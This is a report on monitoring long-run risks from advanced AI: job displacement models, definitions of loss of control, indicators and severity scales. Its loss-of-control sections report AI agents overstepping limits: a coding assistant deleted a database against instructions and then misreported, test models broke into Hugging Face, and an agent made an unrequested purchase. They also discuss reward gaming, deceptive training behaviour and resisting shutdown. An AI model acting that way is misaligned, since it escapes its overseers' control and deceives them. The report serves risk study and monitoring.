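# Monitoring long-run catastrophic and structural risks from advanced AI and robotics

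## What is monitored and why early evidence is weak

Monitoring the long-run risks of AI means collecting evidence, year after year, on whether advanced AI and robots are making large, lasting harm more likely. Most of the attention goes to general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse images and operate other software, and which companies adapt to many kinds of work. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier AI. Many now work as agents, which carry out a series of actions with little human oversight, and developers are building similar models into robots. Monitors may work in a ministry, a statistical office or a specialised body such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government. Their job is to notice a harm early enough for a government to act on it.

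### Catastrophic and structural risk

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm, up to harm from which society could not recover. One example is a novice making a biological weapon with an AI model's help. It is unclear how far practical obstacles would prevent this, but several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule it out, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

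Structural risks come from how AI changes the economy, institutions or the balance of power, rather than from a single failure or attacker. For example, if machines become cheaper than staff for most office work, a large part of the population may lose its income even though each employer's decision to replace staff is reasonable and each system works as its makers intended.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, brought this way of thinking into the debate. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse, and both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm: the system that failed, or the criminal who used it. Their historical counterexample is 1914. On one prominent reading, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and so helped to start and widen the First World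 War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. (Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, which is a warning in itself about how long it can take to settle a structural cause.)

The war was also a catastrophe, so the terms "catastrophic" and "structural" overlap. The first refers to the size of a harm and the second to how it comes about. The difference affects what a monitor looks for, because an attack or a malfunction is an event that someone can report, while a structural harm may show up only as a trend.

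Structural risk also has no sharp boundary. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count this as an accident with structural causes. A later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, fairly points out that reserving the term for risks in which such causes are especially important leaves the category with vague boundaries.

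### Three harms

The *International AI Safety Report* is the main shared summary of the science. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned the series, and the second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations advised the writers, who had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and accept that a risk may belong to more than one. They use "systemic" for risks that result from widespread deployment across society, which is close to "structural". The EU's AI Act uses the word differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

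Three harms matter most for long-run monitoring, and they fall under different headings in that scheme.

Mass displacement is a systemic risk in which people across much of an economy lose jobs or paid tasks because machines now do the work. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others expect employment and wages to fall substantially. Bengio and colleagues found no change in overall employment in the evidence they reviewed, but they did find some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

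Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control and control is difficult or impossible to regain. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction and define it strictly, requiring that there be no clear path to regaining control. In February 2026, they judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause this. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, used a broader definition in September, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The panel's definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

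The panel had in mind a July incident in which OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio said that three conditions had come together in a real system: a goal at odds with what people wanted, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. People eventually stopped the attack, so under the strict definition it was a near miss at most. The panel, however, held that stopping one attack does not ensure that people can reliably control agents. Two monitors using different definitions could record this incident differently and both be right, which is a good reason to publish the definition along with the count.

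Gradual disempowerment is people's slow loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, and it can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a study from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, distinguishes losing control *of* AI, where a system gets around its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, where people gradually hand over their agency. The nearest heading in the international report is "risks to human autonomy", and most of the evidence there concerns individuals' skills, trust in automated advice and attachment to chatbots. Bengio and colleagues consider it highly speculative that such losses could add up across a whole society, and they find no empirical method for measuring the total.

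### Indicators and what they measure

During the Cold War, US analysts developed a method called indications and warning to anticipate missile launches and troop build-ups. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply it to AI. An indicator is something observable whose change would suggest that a harm is approaching or under way. Analysts choose indicators in advance so that they cannot later search the data for figures that suit their fears or hopes. An indication is documented evidence that someone has observed that change.

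Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose deception of human operators as one indicator of loss of control. In their example from 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, generated more than 4,000 fictitious user records, and wrongly stated that nobody could restore the data. They interpret the fake records as concealment. That may be right, but models also invent facts because they are unreliable. The traces can look much the same, so a careful record separates what the system did from why it might have done it.

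A leading indicator changes before a harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Unemployment lags because employers have already cut jobs by the time it rises. Vacancies for junior writers might lead if employers stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Researchers can't check whether an indicator changes before a harm until the harm has occurred, so they can only hypothesize about which indicators lead for harms that have never occurred.

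It also matters whether an indicator measures a capability, its use or its effect. For a system that finds tumours in medical images, accuracy in a laboratory test is a capability, the number of hospitals that work with it is a measure of use, and what happens to patients and doctors is the effect. Years can pass between these stages. Bengio and colleagues note that diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training before they spread. There may also be effects that no test of the system could reveal. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours *without* AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

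Labour-market studies often report exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could in principle do or assist, whether or not any employer uses it. Exposure measures capability, so a headline that converts it directly into job losses leaves out whether employers adopt AI and how adoption affects jobs.

### The evidence dilemma and the range for 2030

AI capabilities can change within months, while evidence about their effects on society takes much longer to gather. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early, on weak evidence, may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers have but outsiders lack. Commercial competition and slow institutions make it worse because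 they can hold back a response even when the evidence is available.

The choice is harder because nobody knows how fast the technology will move. The international report includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It treats all four as plausible and assigns no probabilities.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Physical work | Historical parallel |
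|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need much human support | Cannot cope with changing surroundings | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can operate a computer and carry out longer tasks | Only in limited, controlled places such as factories | Antibiotic discovery after its "golden era" |
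| Progress continues | Complete many professional digital tasks that might take a person a month | Some tasks outside controlled places | Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals autonomously | Complex tasks in many industries, though mostly still behind people | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

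These futures call for different monitoring. If progress stalls, displacement will depend on how quickly employers adopt existing systems, and regular surveys of firms should detect much of it. If progress accelerates, a yearly survey of the labour market could be badly out of date. The robotics column shows slower progress than the rest, so office work and manual work may need separate watch lists. Bengio and colleagues conclude that governments need contingency plans for several scenarios.

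Their evidence stops at December 2025. A letter that AISI's leaders sent to the British prime minister in November 2026 gives newer figures on AI speeding up AI research, which the fastest scenario partly depends on. According to Inc. Russia's account of the letter, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed agents whose daily output equalled almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. AISI's leaders thought progress could speed up considerably in 2027, but they called this conjecture. They said progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power and new training data, and by models' inability to interpret ambiguous results without help.

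### Why monitoring is hard here

Insurers estimate the risk of fire from past fires, but there is no comparable record of AI systems escaping control for good or of societies losing their influence to machines, so these risks have no known base rate. Writing before the Hugging Face attack, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reported finding all seven of their indicators in experiments, research or live products, but conceded that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. The link from these indicators to the harm rests on theory because nobody has yet observed one lead to the other.

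Without a base rate, forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements differ. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", who are generalists with proven forecasting skill. Job displacement is a partial exception, since there are data from earlier waves of automation. Much of the disagreement among economists is about whether those waves are a good guide to this one.

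Official statistics change slowly because statistical offices keep their questions and occupational categories stable, so that years can be compared, and need time to collect and check the answers. A question drafted with chatbots in mind may miss agents entirely. Reports and tests designed to track AI also fall behind. The international report's leadership argued in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not keep up, and began publishing shorter updates between editions. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated cyberattack, and an OpenAI model solved it in just over five hours the first time AISI used the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The simulated network had no human defenders, so the result does not translate directly to real attacks. But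 a test that the best model passes on first use cannot measure further improvement.

The figures on research at Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies themselves. Developers know which safety problems arose in training and how their models did on internal tests, and they often have better models in-house than any outsider can examine. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the AISI letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, some of those models may never reach the market, and officials risk learning late what they can do. Trade secrets and security are legitimate reasons to withhold information, but withholding it can also hide bad practice. AISI does get access to some models before launch, and several governments have begun to introduce disclosure and incident-reporting measures. For now, a monitor who relies on a company's figures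 should say so beside each one and look for independent evidence to compare it with.

A monitor first describes how each harm would come about, because it can't choose sensible indicators for a process it hasn't described. It then chooses and measures the indicators, judges whether AI caused the changes they show, and collects reports of incidents. It uses this material to assess the risk (UK practice separates acute emergencies from chronic, slow-building problems) and set a warning level, a step on a published scale that sums up the indications. Some warnings will be false alarms, and the scale has to allow for them. Finally, the monitor gets the warning to a body that has the power, and preferably the duty, to act on it.

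## How automation could lead to mass job displacement

Machines have taken over particular jobs for centuries without leaving most people out of work, so a forecast of mass displacement needs more than a list of things AI can do. The argument for it is a chain of six links:

1. AI systems or robots become able to do a task.
2. Using them costs less than paying a person.
3. Firms adopt them.
4. Demand for labour falls in the affected work.
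5. New tasks for people don't make up the loss.
6. Wages, tax revenue and workers' bargaining power fall across the economy.

An AI tool may be able to do a task without making it cheaper, because the price of the software is only part of the cost. British social workers widely report that AI transcription tools cut their paperwork. But they remain legally accountable for the notes, so they have to check for invented or harmful statements before these enter a case file, according to *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, a submission to a parliamentary committee by the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions.

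A firm that adopts AI may end up employing more people or fewer. Suppose AI lets an accountant handle twice as many clients. If lower fees triple the number of clients, the firm needs 50% more accountants. If the number of clients rises by only 50%, the firm can let a quarter of its accountants go. The TUC, drawing on work by Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, adds that the effect depends on whether automating a task makes the rest of the worker's job more valuable, and on how many different tasks the job contains. Lorry driving has few core tasks, so it is easier to automate completely than a job that mixes judgement, strategy and dealing with clients.

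### The task model

Economists usually use a task model to analyse how automation could displace jobs. The model treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever costs less. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses it to separate the ways technology changes the demand for labour.

The displacement effect is the loss of tasks that machines take over. The productivity effect works against this loss, because automation lowers costs, output grows, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage. An insurer that automates its claims handling, for example, displaces clerks. If its policies become cheaper and sell better, it needs more sales staff. It may also create a job auditing the automated decisions.

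Whether workers gain overall depends on the relative size of these effects. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces can therefore harm workers more than a spectacular technology, because it has the full displacement effect but hardly any productivity effect.

### A worked example

In the simplest version of the model, each task receives a fixed share of spending, so labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. The average wage is then

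average wage = (share of tasks people do × output) ÷ number of workers.

Suppose output is 100 and people do 60% of the tasks, so that workers together earn 60. If automation cuts their share of tasks to 50% and the number of workers stays the same, the average wage falls unless output rises by at least 20%, to 120. If output rises to 110, workers earn 55 and the average wage drops by about 8%. If it rises to 130, they earn 65 and the average wage rises by about 8%. If new tasks bring the human share back up to 55%, output has to grow by only 9% to keep wages from falling.

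The economist Alex Tabarrok extends this arithmetic over ten years in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). He assumes that without AI, output per person would grow 2% a year and labour would keep 60% of it, and asks how much the government would have to transfer to workers to keep them on that path.

| View | Growth per year | Labour's share after ten years | Transfer needed |
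|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few tasks and adds little output | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| AI also creates new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

Workers lose in the mildest case because growth hardly changes, but gain in the middle case even though labour's share of income falls further. Someone monitoring only that share would wrongly conclude that workers do worse in the middle case. Tabarrok concludes that redistribution would be manageable even with very large displacement, but this depends on the growth occurring and on a government making the transfer. He also acknowledges that totals can hide large losses in particular occupations.

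Tax revenue follows a similar calculation. Suppose a government takes 30% of labour income and 15% of income from capital (rates invented for the example). With output at 100 it collects 24 when labour's share is 60%, and 22.5 when the share is 50%. Output has to grow by about 7% to make up the difference. That is less than the 20% that wages need, so revenue could hold up while workers lose, although spending on benefits would probably rise. The TUC reports that Britain's fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, raised the risk to the tax base in March 2026. Tabarrok would move taxation from payrolls to consumption. The Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan would rather have firms pay a tax for each AI agent that replaces staff, according to Vickers, in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*

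Workers lose bargaining power when their employer could automate their work, even if it never does, because the employer has less to fear from a strike or a resignation. There is no similar formula for calculating bargaining power.

The one-to-one link between tasks and income is a simplification. If tasks depend on one another, as most do, people who perform the last tasks that machines can't do may earn a premium. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a starting point chosen to match labour's actual share of income, in which people do about 39% of tasks and receive 66% of income. The paper mainly examines what happens to this premium as machines get closer to doing the remaining tasks.

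### When machines can do every task

In this literature, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can perform every task a person can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit of what machines can do moves steadily up the ranking.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on how scarce labour is relative to capital. As long as there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each remaining one, an extra worker is worth more than an extra machine. Automation spreads machines over more tasks and crowds people into fewer. Wages rise at first because the economy becomes more productive, then fall as labour becomes less scarce relative to capital. At some point people start to compete with machines in automated tasks, and the wage drops to the return on an equivalent machine.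 Korinek and Suh call this a collapse, although the wage does not fall to zero.

Wages can fall suddenly as automation spreads. In one illustration, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour and the tasks depend heavily on one another. Wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of the tasks, then drop by about 85% once the machines' share passes about 83%. Wages reach their lowest point while one task in eleven still requires people. The numbers are hypothetical and the illustration holds the stock of capital fixed, but if the mechanism is right, healthy wage growth is a poor indicator of whether a collapse is near.

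The stock of capital grows because high returns lead people to invest. More machines make workers scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate several scenarios. If there are always harder tasks left and machines take over 1% of the remaining ones each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise indefinitely. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse no matter how much people save. With full automation after five years, this happens in about the third year. If AI rapidly automates a large block of work but leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages also collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. At the start, this temporary fall might look the same as a lasting one.

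Other assumptions can change the result. If land or minerals are fixed in supply and receive a tenth of all income, labour eventually stops being scarce even under slow automation. In the simulation, this happens after 25 years. The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) puts the actual share of natural resources below 5%, so that date may be too early. Automating research could raise wages along with everything else, and so could reserving enough jobs for people.

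Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation would almost certainly shrink labour's share of income towards zero, but that theory doesn't determine whether wages would rise or fall. They compare humanoid robots to immigrants, who raise the total pay of existing workers if their strengths differ from those workers' strengths. Even slight differences allow gains from working together, and the economy would have an enormous number of robots to work with. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, that gain disappears, and wages can even fall because investors may move money from the equipment that makes people productive into more robots.

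*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) seems to reach a more comforting answer. In the model of Restrepo, a Yale economist and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, labour's share of income also falls to zero, because the wage for any skill can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would replicate it. Yet total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much outside it.

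The two results are more similar than they appear. Restrepo starts from an economy in which people are the only input. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy with no automated tasks. The collapse is a fall from the much higher wages of the stage in between, when people work with plentiful machines that can't replace them. Today's workers are in that middle stage. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the zone needs other scarce resources, because it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Real workers need land, energy and equipment, so his wage floor could be well below what they earn now.

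In all these models, wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one, so automation harms workers by lowering their pay. In practice, some workers would become unemployed instead, because of minimum wages, benefits and the time it takes to retrain. Monitoring displacement therefore requires tracking both wages and employment.

### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is that the argument commits the lump-of-labour fallacy when it moves from lost tasks to a lasting shortage of work, by assuming that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Anyone who counts the jobs AI could do and presents the total as future unemployment does commit the fallacy, but the argument here avoids it because it leaves open how many new tasks will appear. The TUC agrees that the amount of work isn't fixed, and asks when new jobs will appear, how good they will be and who will be able to get them.

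The record of earlier technologies is a stronger challenge to the same step. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, and among professionals the figure was 74%, according to research by David Autor and colleagues that *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) summarises. The pace of job creation is harder to measure. Autor's data put 11.4% of labour in 2000 in titles added during the previous decade, while another researcher, Lin, started from a different catalogue of titles and found 4.4%. Any measure of whether new tasks are keeping up with automation is likely to be similarly uncertain.

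New tasks have not always appeared fast enough to make up for the work lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) argues that new tasks are likely to lag because they need training, regulation and reorganised firms, all of which change more slowly than software. The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, modelled such a lag. In the scenario it considered most likely, AI displaces nearly 1.5 million British workers in total and new tasks take five years to offset each loss, Vickers reports. In its worst case, the lag is ten years and three million workers are displaced. The institute thought this unlikely because AI would have to replace workers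 very well without creating any new products or services.

Trammell and Korinek point out that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that match all of them can also do any new task that people could. Past technologies never came close to that point, so the historical record, though good evidence about partial automation, is poor evidence about full automation.

Some economists expect, because of comparative advantage, that people will always have work, even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI system is ten times as good as a person at legal research and twice as good at running a reception desk. If computing power is limited, it is more useful in research, so people keep the reception job. This is a sound objection to the claim that demand for labour will fall, but it doesn't establish how much the receptionist will earn. *Organizing Intelligence*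 (2026) states that people can stay cost-effective if their wages reflect their productivity relative to AI and the cost of computing, and still exceed what they could get without the job. In its model, AGI can lower wages without reducing employment. If the computing power to run the desk costs £1 an hour, nobody will pay a person much more than that for the same service.

Restrepo disputes the use of the principle of comparative advantage for another reason. Some work is essential to growth, such as producing energy or food, and the number of people is roughly fixed. If any of this work were left to people alone, their limited number would hold back the whole economy, so machines eventually do some of it too, even where people have the comparative advantage.

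Perhaps people will simply prefer people. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's suggestions of childcare, sport and the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI itself. If the customer is paying for a human being, a machine can't do the task however capable it is, so this objection denies the capability link for some kinds of work. They add that sailboats and horses lost most of their former uses, yet total spending on them has not dwindled to nothing. (Spending on horses is not quite the same as jobs for horses.)

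Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would survive a large enough gap in quality. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. He expects people to keep some work in hospitality and live performance, but the cost of automating that work would cap its pay. Korinek and Suh find that jobs reserved for people can keep wages growing if there are enough of them. The dispute is therefore about how many such jobs there would be, since a few well-paid musicians and priests would not support wages across a whole country.

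The last objection is that firms may adopt AI slowly. The TUC describes the use of AI at work as "broad but shallow", except in software development, and thinks a rapid collapse in employment is unlikely. If firms take decades to reorganise, the later links in the chain will have little effect for now. Trammell and Korinek reply that slow adoption only postpones the problem, because if a machine can do the work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make it cheaper than a human worker.

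Postponement still helps a good deal because it gives investment and new tasks time to catch up. In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation can raise wages considerably, though it reduces output. The Tony Blair Institute's central scenario has redundancies peaking around 2040, but Carsten Jung of IPPR, another British think tank, told Vickers that AI agents, which were at an early stage when he made his own estimates, could bring the change forward.

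The best reasons to doubt that mass displacement is close are that adoption is slow and that new kinds of work have appeared in the past. A monitor can try to measure how fast adoption proceeds and how fast new work appears. Comparative advantage and the demand for human services are stronger reasons to expect that people will have some work than that the work will pay well.

### Evidence for and against each link

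Most of the observations below have other possible explanations. For example, job vacancies also fall in a recession, so a fall in vacancies supports the causal chain from automation to job displacement only if a recession has been ruled out as the cause.

| Link | Would support it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the task | Systems complete whole pieces of real work to a professional standard | Systems pass tests, but people still have to finish or redo the work, or customers insist on a person |
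| It costs less than a person | The full cost of an acceptable result, including checking and liability, falls below the cost of staff | Checking uses up the savings, or computing power becomes dearer as demand for it grows |
| Firms adopt it | Firms move from trials to routine use and redesign jobs around it | Use stays occasional, or firms go back to staff after a trial |
| Demand for labour falls | Hours and vacancies shrink in the affected work while output holds steady or grows | Lower prices bring in so many customers that employers hire more people |
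| New tasks don't make up the loss | Displaced workers stay out of work or move to worse-paid existing jobs, and machines soon take over new tasks as well | New kinds of work employ people at similar pay within a few years |
| Wages, tax revenue and bargaining power fall | Total pay drops below the path expected without AI, tax receipts weaken, and staff in profitable firms accept worse terms | Labour's share shrinks, but output grows fast enough for pay and revenue to keep rising, and workers still win good terms |

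## How people could lose control of an AI system

People lose control of an AI system when it does something they don't want and they can't stop it. Mass displacement, by contrast, could happen even if every machine worked as its owner intended. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility of losing control in the early years of computing. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Researchers still disagree about what counts as losing control.

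### Three definitions and one purchase

Under the strict definition used by Bengio and colleagues, loss of control occurs only when nobody has control of an AI system and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the term when a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. That operator may be a single company, so their definition can cover much smaller harms.

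The broadest definition of loss of control is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. The definition covers any of seven kinds of behaviour, including acting against instructions, breaking operators' rules, exceeding the intended scope and subverting shutdown. Only the seventh, a catch-all for unpredictable behaviour, mentions harm, and none depends on whether people could regain control.

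A monitor could classify the same incident differently depending on the definition used. In one case, a user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and the agent bought it. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. Under the Senate bill, this is a loss-of-control scenario on at least three counts, because the agent ignored an instruction, broke a rule and exceeded its scope. Under the other two definitions, it almost certainly isn't. The table adds the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and a hypothetical case in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, which slows recovery.

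| Definition | What it requires | Unrequested purchase | Infrastructure lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | Any of seven kinds of unintended behaviour | Counts | Counts |
| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Counts on a literal reading | Counts |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The operator can't prevent, constrain or reverse the results | Doesn't count if the user can stop the agent and cancel the order | Counts |
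| Bengio and colleagues | Nobody has control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Doesn't count | Counts if recovery is costly enough |

A country whose firms run millions of agents could record thousands of cases a year under the bill's definition and none under Bengio and colleagues' definition. One solution is to record every case that meets the broader definition, along with what it took to regain control, so that anyone can recount the cases using a narrower one.

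The same person can also use "loss of control" to mean different things. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define it as a hypothetical state, but in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili described it as a gradual erosion of human oversight that is already happening. Both statements may be defensible.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) would define loss of control by what people can no longer do rather than by what AI systems can do. Under that definition, a court overwhelmed by AI-generated false evidence would have lost control of its own work, even if no AI system had gained control. That harm is real, but it is closer to gradual disempowerment than to an AI system escaping. The rest of this section covers systems that work against human control or evade it.

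### The argument in four steps

The case for taking such an outcome seriously has four steps:

1. A system has goals its developers did not intend.
2. It has the abilities to pursue them against opposition.
3. Someone deploys it where it can act on them.
4. People cannot correct it in time.

In this section, "goal" describes a system's behaviour. A system has a goal if it keeps steering towards a result when circumstances change. The argument does not depend on whether the system is conscious.

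Unintended goals can arise in training in at least two ways. Developers may reward something that only approximates what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but no better at being right. Or the reward may be correct and the model may learn the wrong lesson from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had kept its skill at getting around the level and applied it to the wrong target. (Somebody could also give a system a harmful goal on purpose.)

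Developers may not notice a system's wrong goal before release, even if they watch how it behaves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that a system that models its own situation well enough could score highly in training whatever its goal, because high scores lead to deployment. Good behaviour in training would then be weak evidence of a good goal. A more intelligent system may not have better goals, since a system can be very good at reaching goals that people would not approve of.

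### Why many goals favour staying switched on

A wrong goal is more dangerous because some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, a pattern the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence. A system trained to ship parcels from a warehouse can't ship any after someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown serves its goal. The same is true of a system trained to prove theorems, and extra money, computing power and access help with both goals. None of this requires hostility, so the computer scientist Stuart Russell attributes the danger to a system's competence rather than to malevolence.

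In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that for most possible reward functions, the best strategy keeps a range of options available. Suppose, for example, that shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on leaves a choice of three others. If someone assigns rewards to the four outcomes at random, shutdown will be best one time in four, so staying on will be better three times in four. With 99 outcomes available to a running system, staying on is better 99 times in 100.

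The argument's weak point is that the theorem concerns randomly chosen goals, whereas developers try to train models to accept correction. A system that valued obeying a shutdown order highly enough would have no reason to resist one. The theorem also describes optimal behaviour, which real models only approximate. Instrumental convergence is therefore a good reason to expect resistance from a capable system with the wrong goals, but it doesn't establish how often the goals will be wrong.

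Resisting shutdown can also backfire on an AI system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system stands to gain 10 by avoiding shutdown and to lose 90 if people catch it trying, because they would then retrain it. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. A weak system with a bad goal would then accept shutdown just as a safe one does, but its behaviour could change once better abilities or wider access raised its chances above 90%. A clean record may therefore be a poor guide to how a system will behave later. This applies only to systems that calculate their chances well. Clumsier ones would try too early, and their failed attempts might be the best warning people get.

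### Abilities, access and correction

To escape human control, an AI system might need to hide its behaviour from overseers, carry out long plans in complicated surroundings, persuade people and keep copies of itself running. Bengio and colleagues stress that it would have to combine several of these abilities over long periods in the real world. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and even about whether a system would need to copy itself.

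What an AI system can do with its abilities depends on where people deploy it. Bengio and colleagues single out three factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. An agent that can open cloud accounts and manage passwords has a way to acquire more computing power that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Access and permission are separate controls, so an agent may be able to read a social media site without having permission to post on it.

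People can fail to correct an AI system for mundane reasons. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses a hazard analysis method from safety engineering and condenses about 250 ways control might fail into about 30 types. Two of these types don't require the AI to deceive anyone. In one, an overseer comes to trust a system with a good record and stops checking its output. In the other, the overseer sees exactly what the system is doing but doesn't recognise the harm, because nobody had put that kind of harm on the list of threats.

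People could also lose control because AI systems act too quickly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes cases in which many AI systems compete for energy or financial liquidity faster than people can intervene. It classes these as accidental, as opposed to adversarial cases, in which a system works to undermine control. It recommends something like a circuit breaker to cut the system off quickly in accidental cases, and a response that can escalate in adversarial ones, presumably because the system may react to the first attempt to stop it. Someone therefore has to judge early which kind of case it is, possibly from evidence that fits both.

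### Degrees of loss of control

People can lose control of an AI system temporarily or permanently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts outcomes by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The unrequested purchase belongs here.
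- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult and expensive to contain, but people can do it. The infrastructure lockout belongs here.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict degrees, which they separate from deviation by a threshold of about $1.4 billion in economic damage. They got this figure by adjusting a $1 billion threshold for inflation. A 2011 US government risk assessment had used that threshold to decide whether a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event.

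The evidence behind the scale is thin. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. Of those, eight were bounded and four were strict. The least costly came to about $30 billion, so the scenarios show that writers on the subject consider large harms, but not that the threshold belongs at $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate for persistence as for severity because they had no better measure. Their graph therefore can't distinguish a very costly failure that someone ends within an hour from a less costly one that nobody can end, though the second may matter more to anyone monitoring these risks.

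Damage is also a lagging measure. An agent that evaded its controls for a week but caused no damage would fall below the threshold. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early signs of something worse, and they list how to identify those deviations as an open question.

### The state of vulnerability

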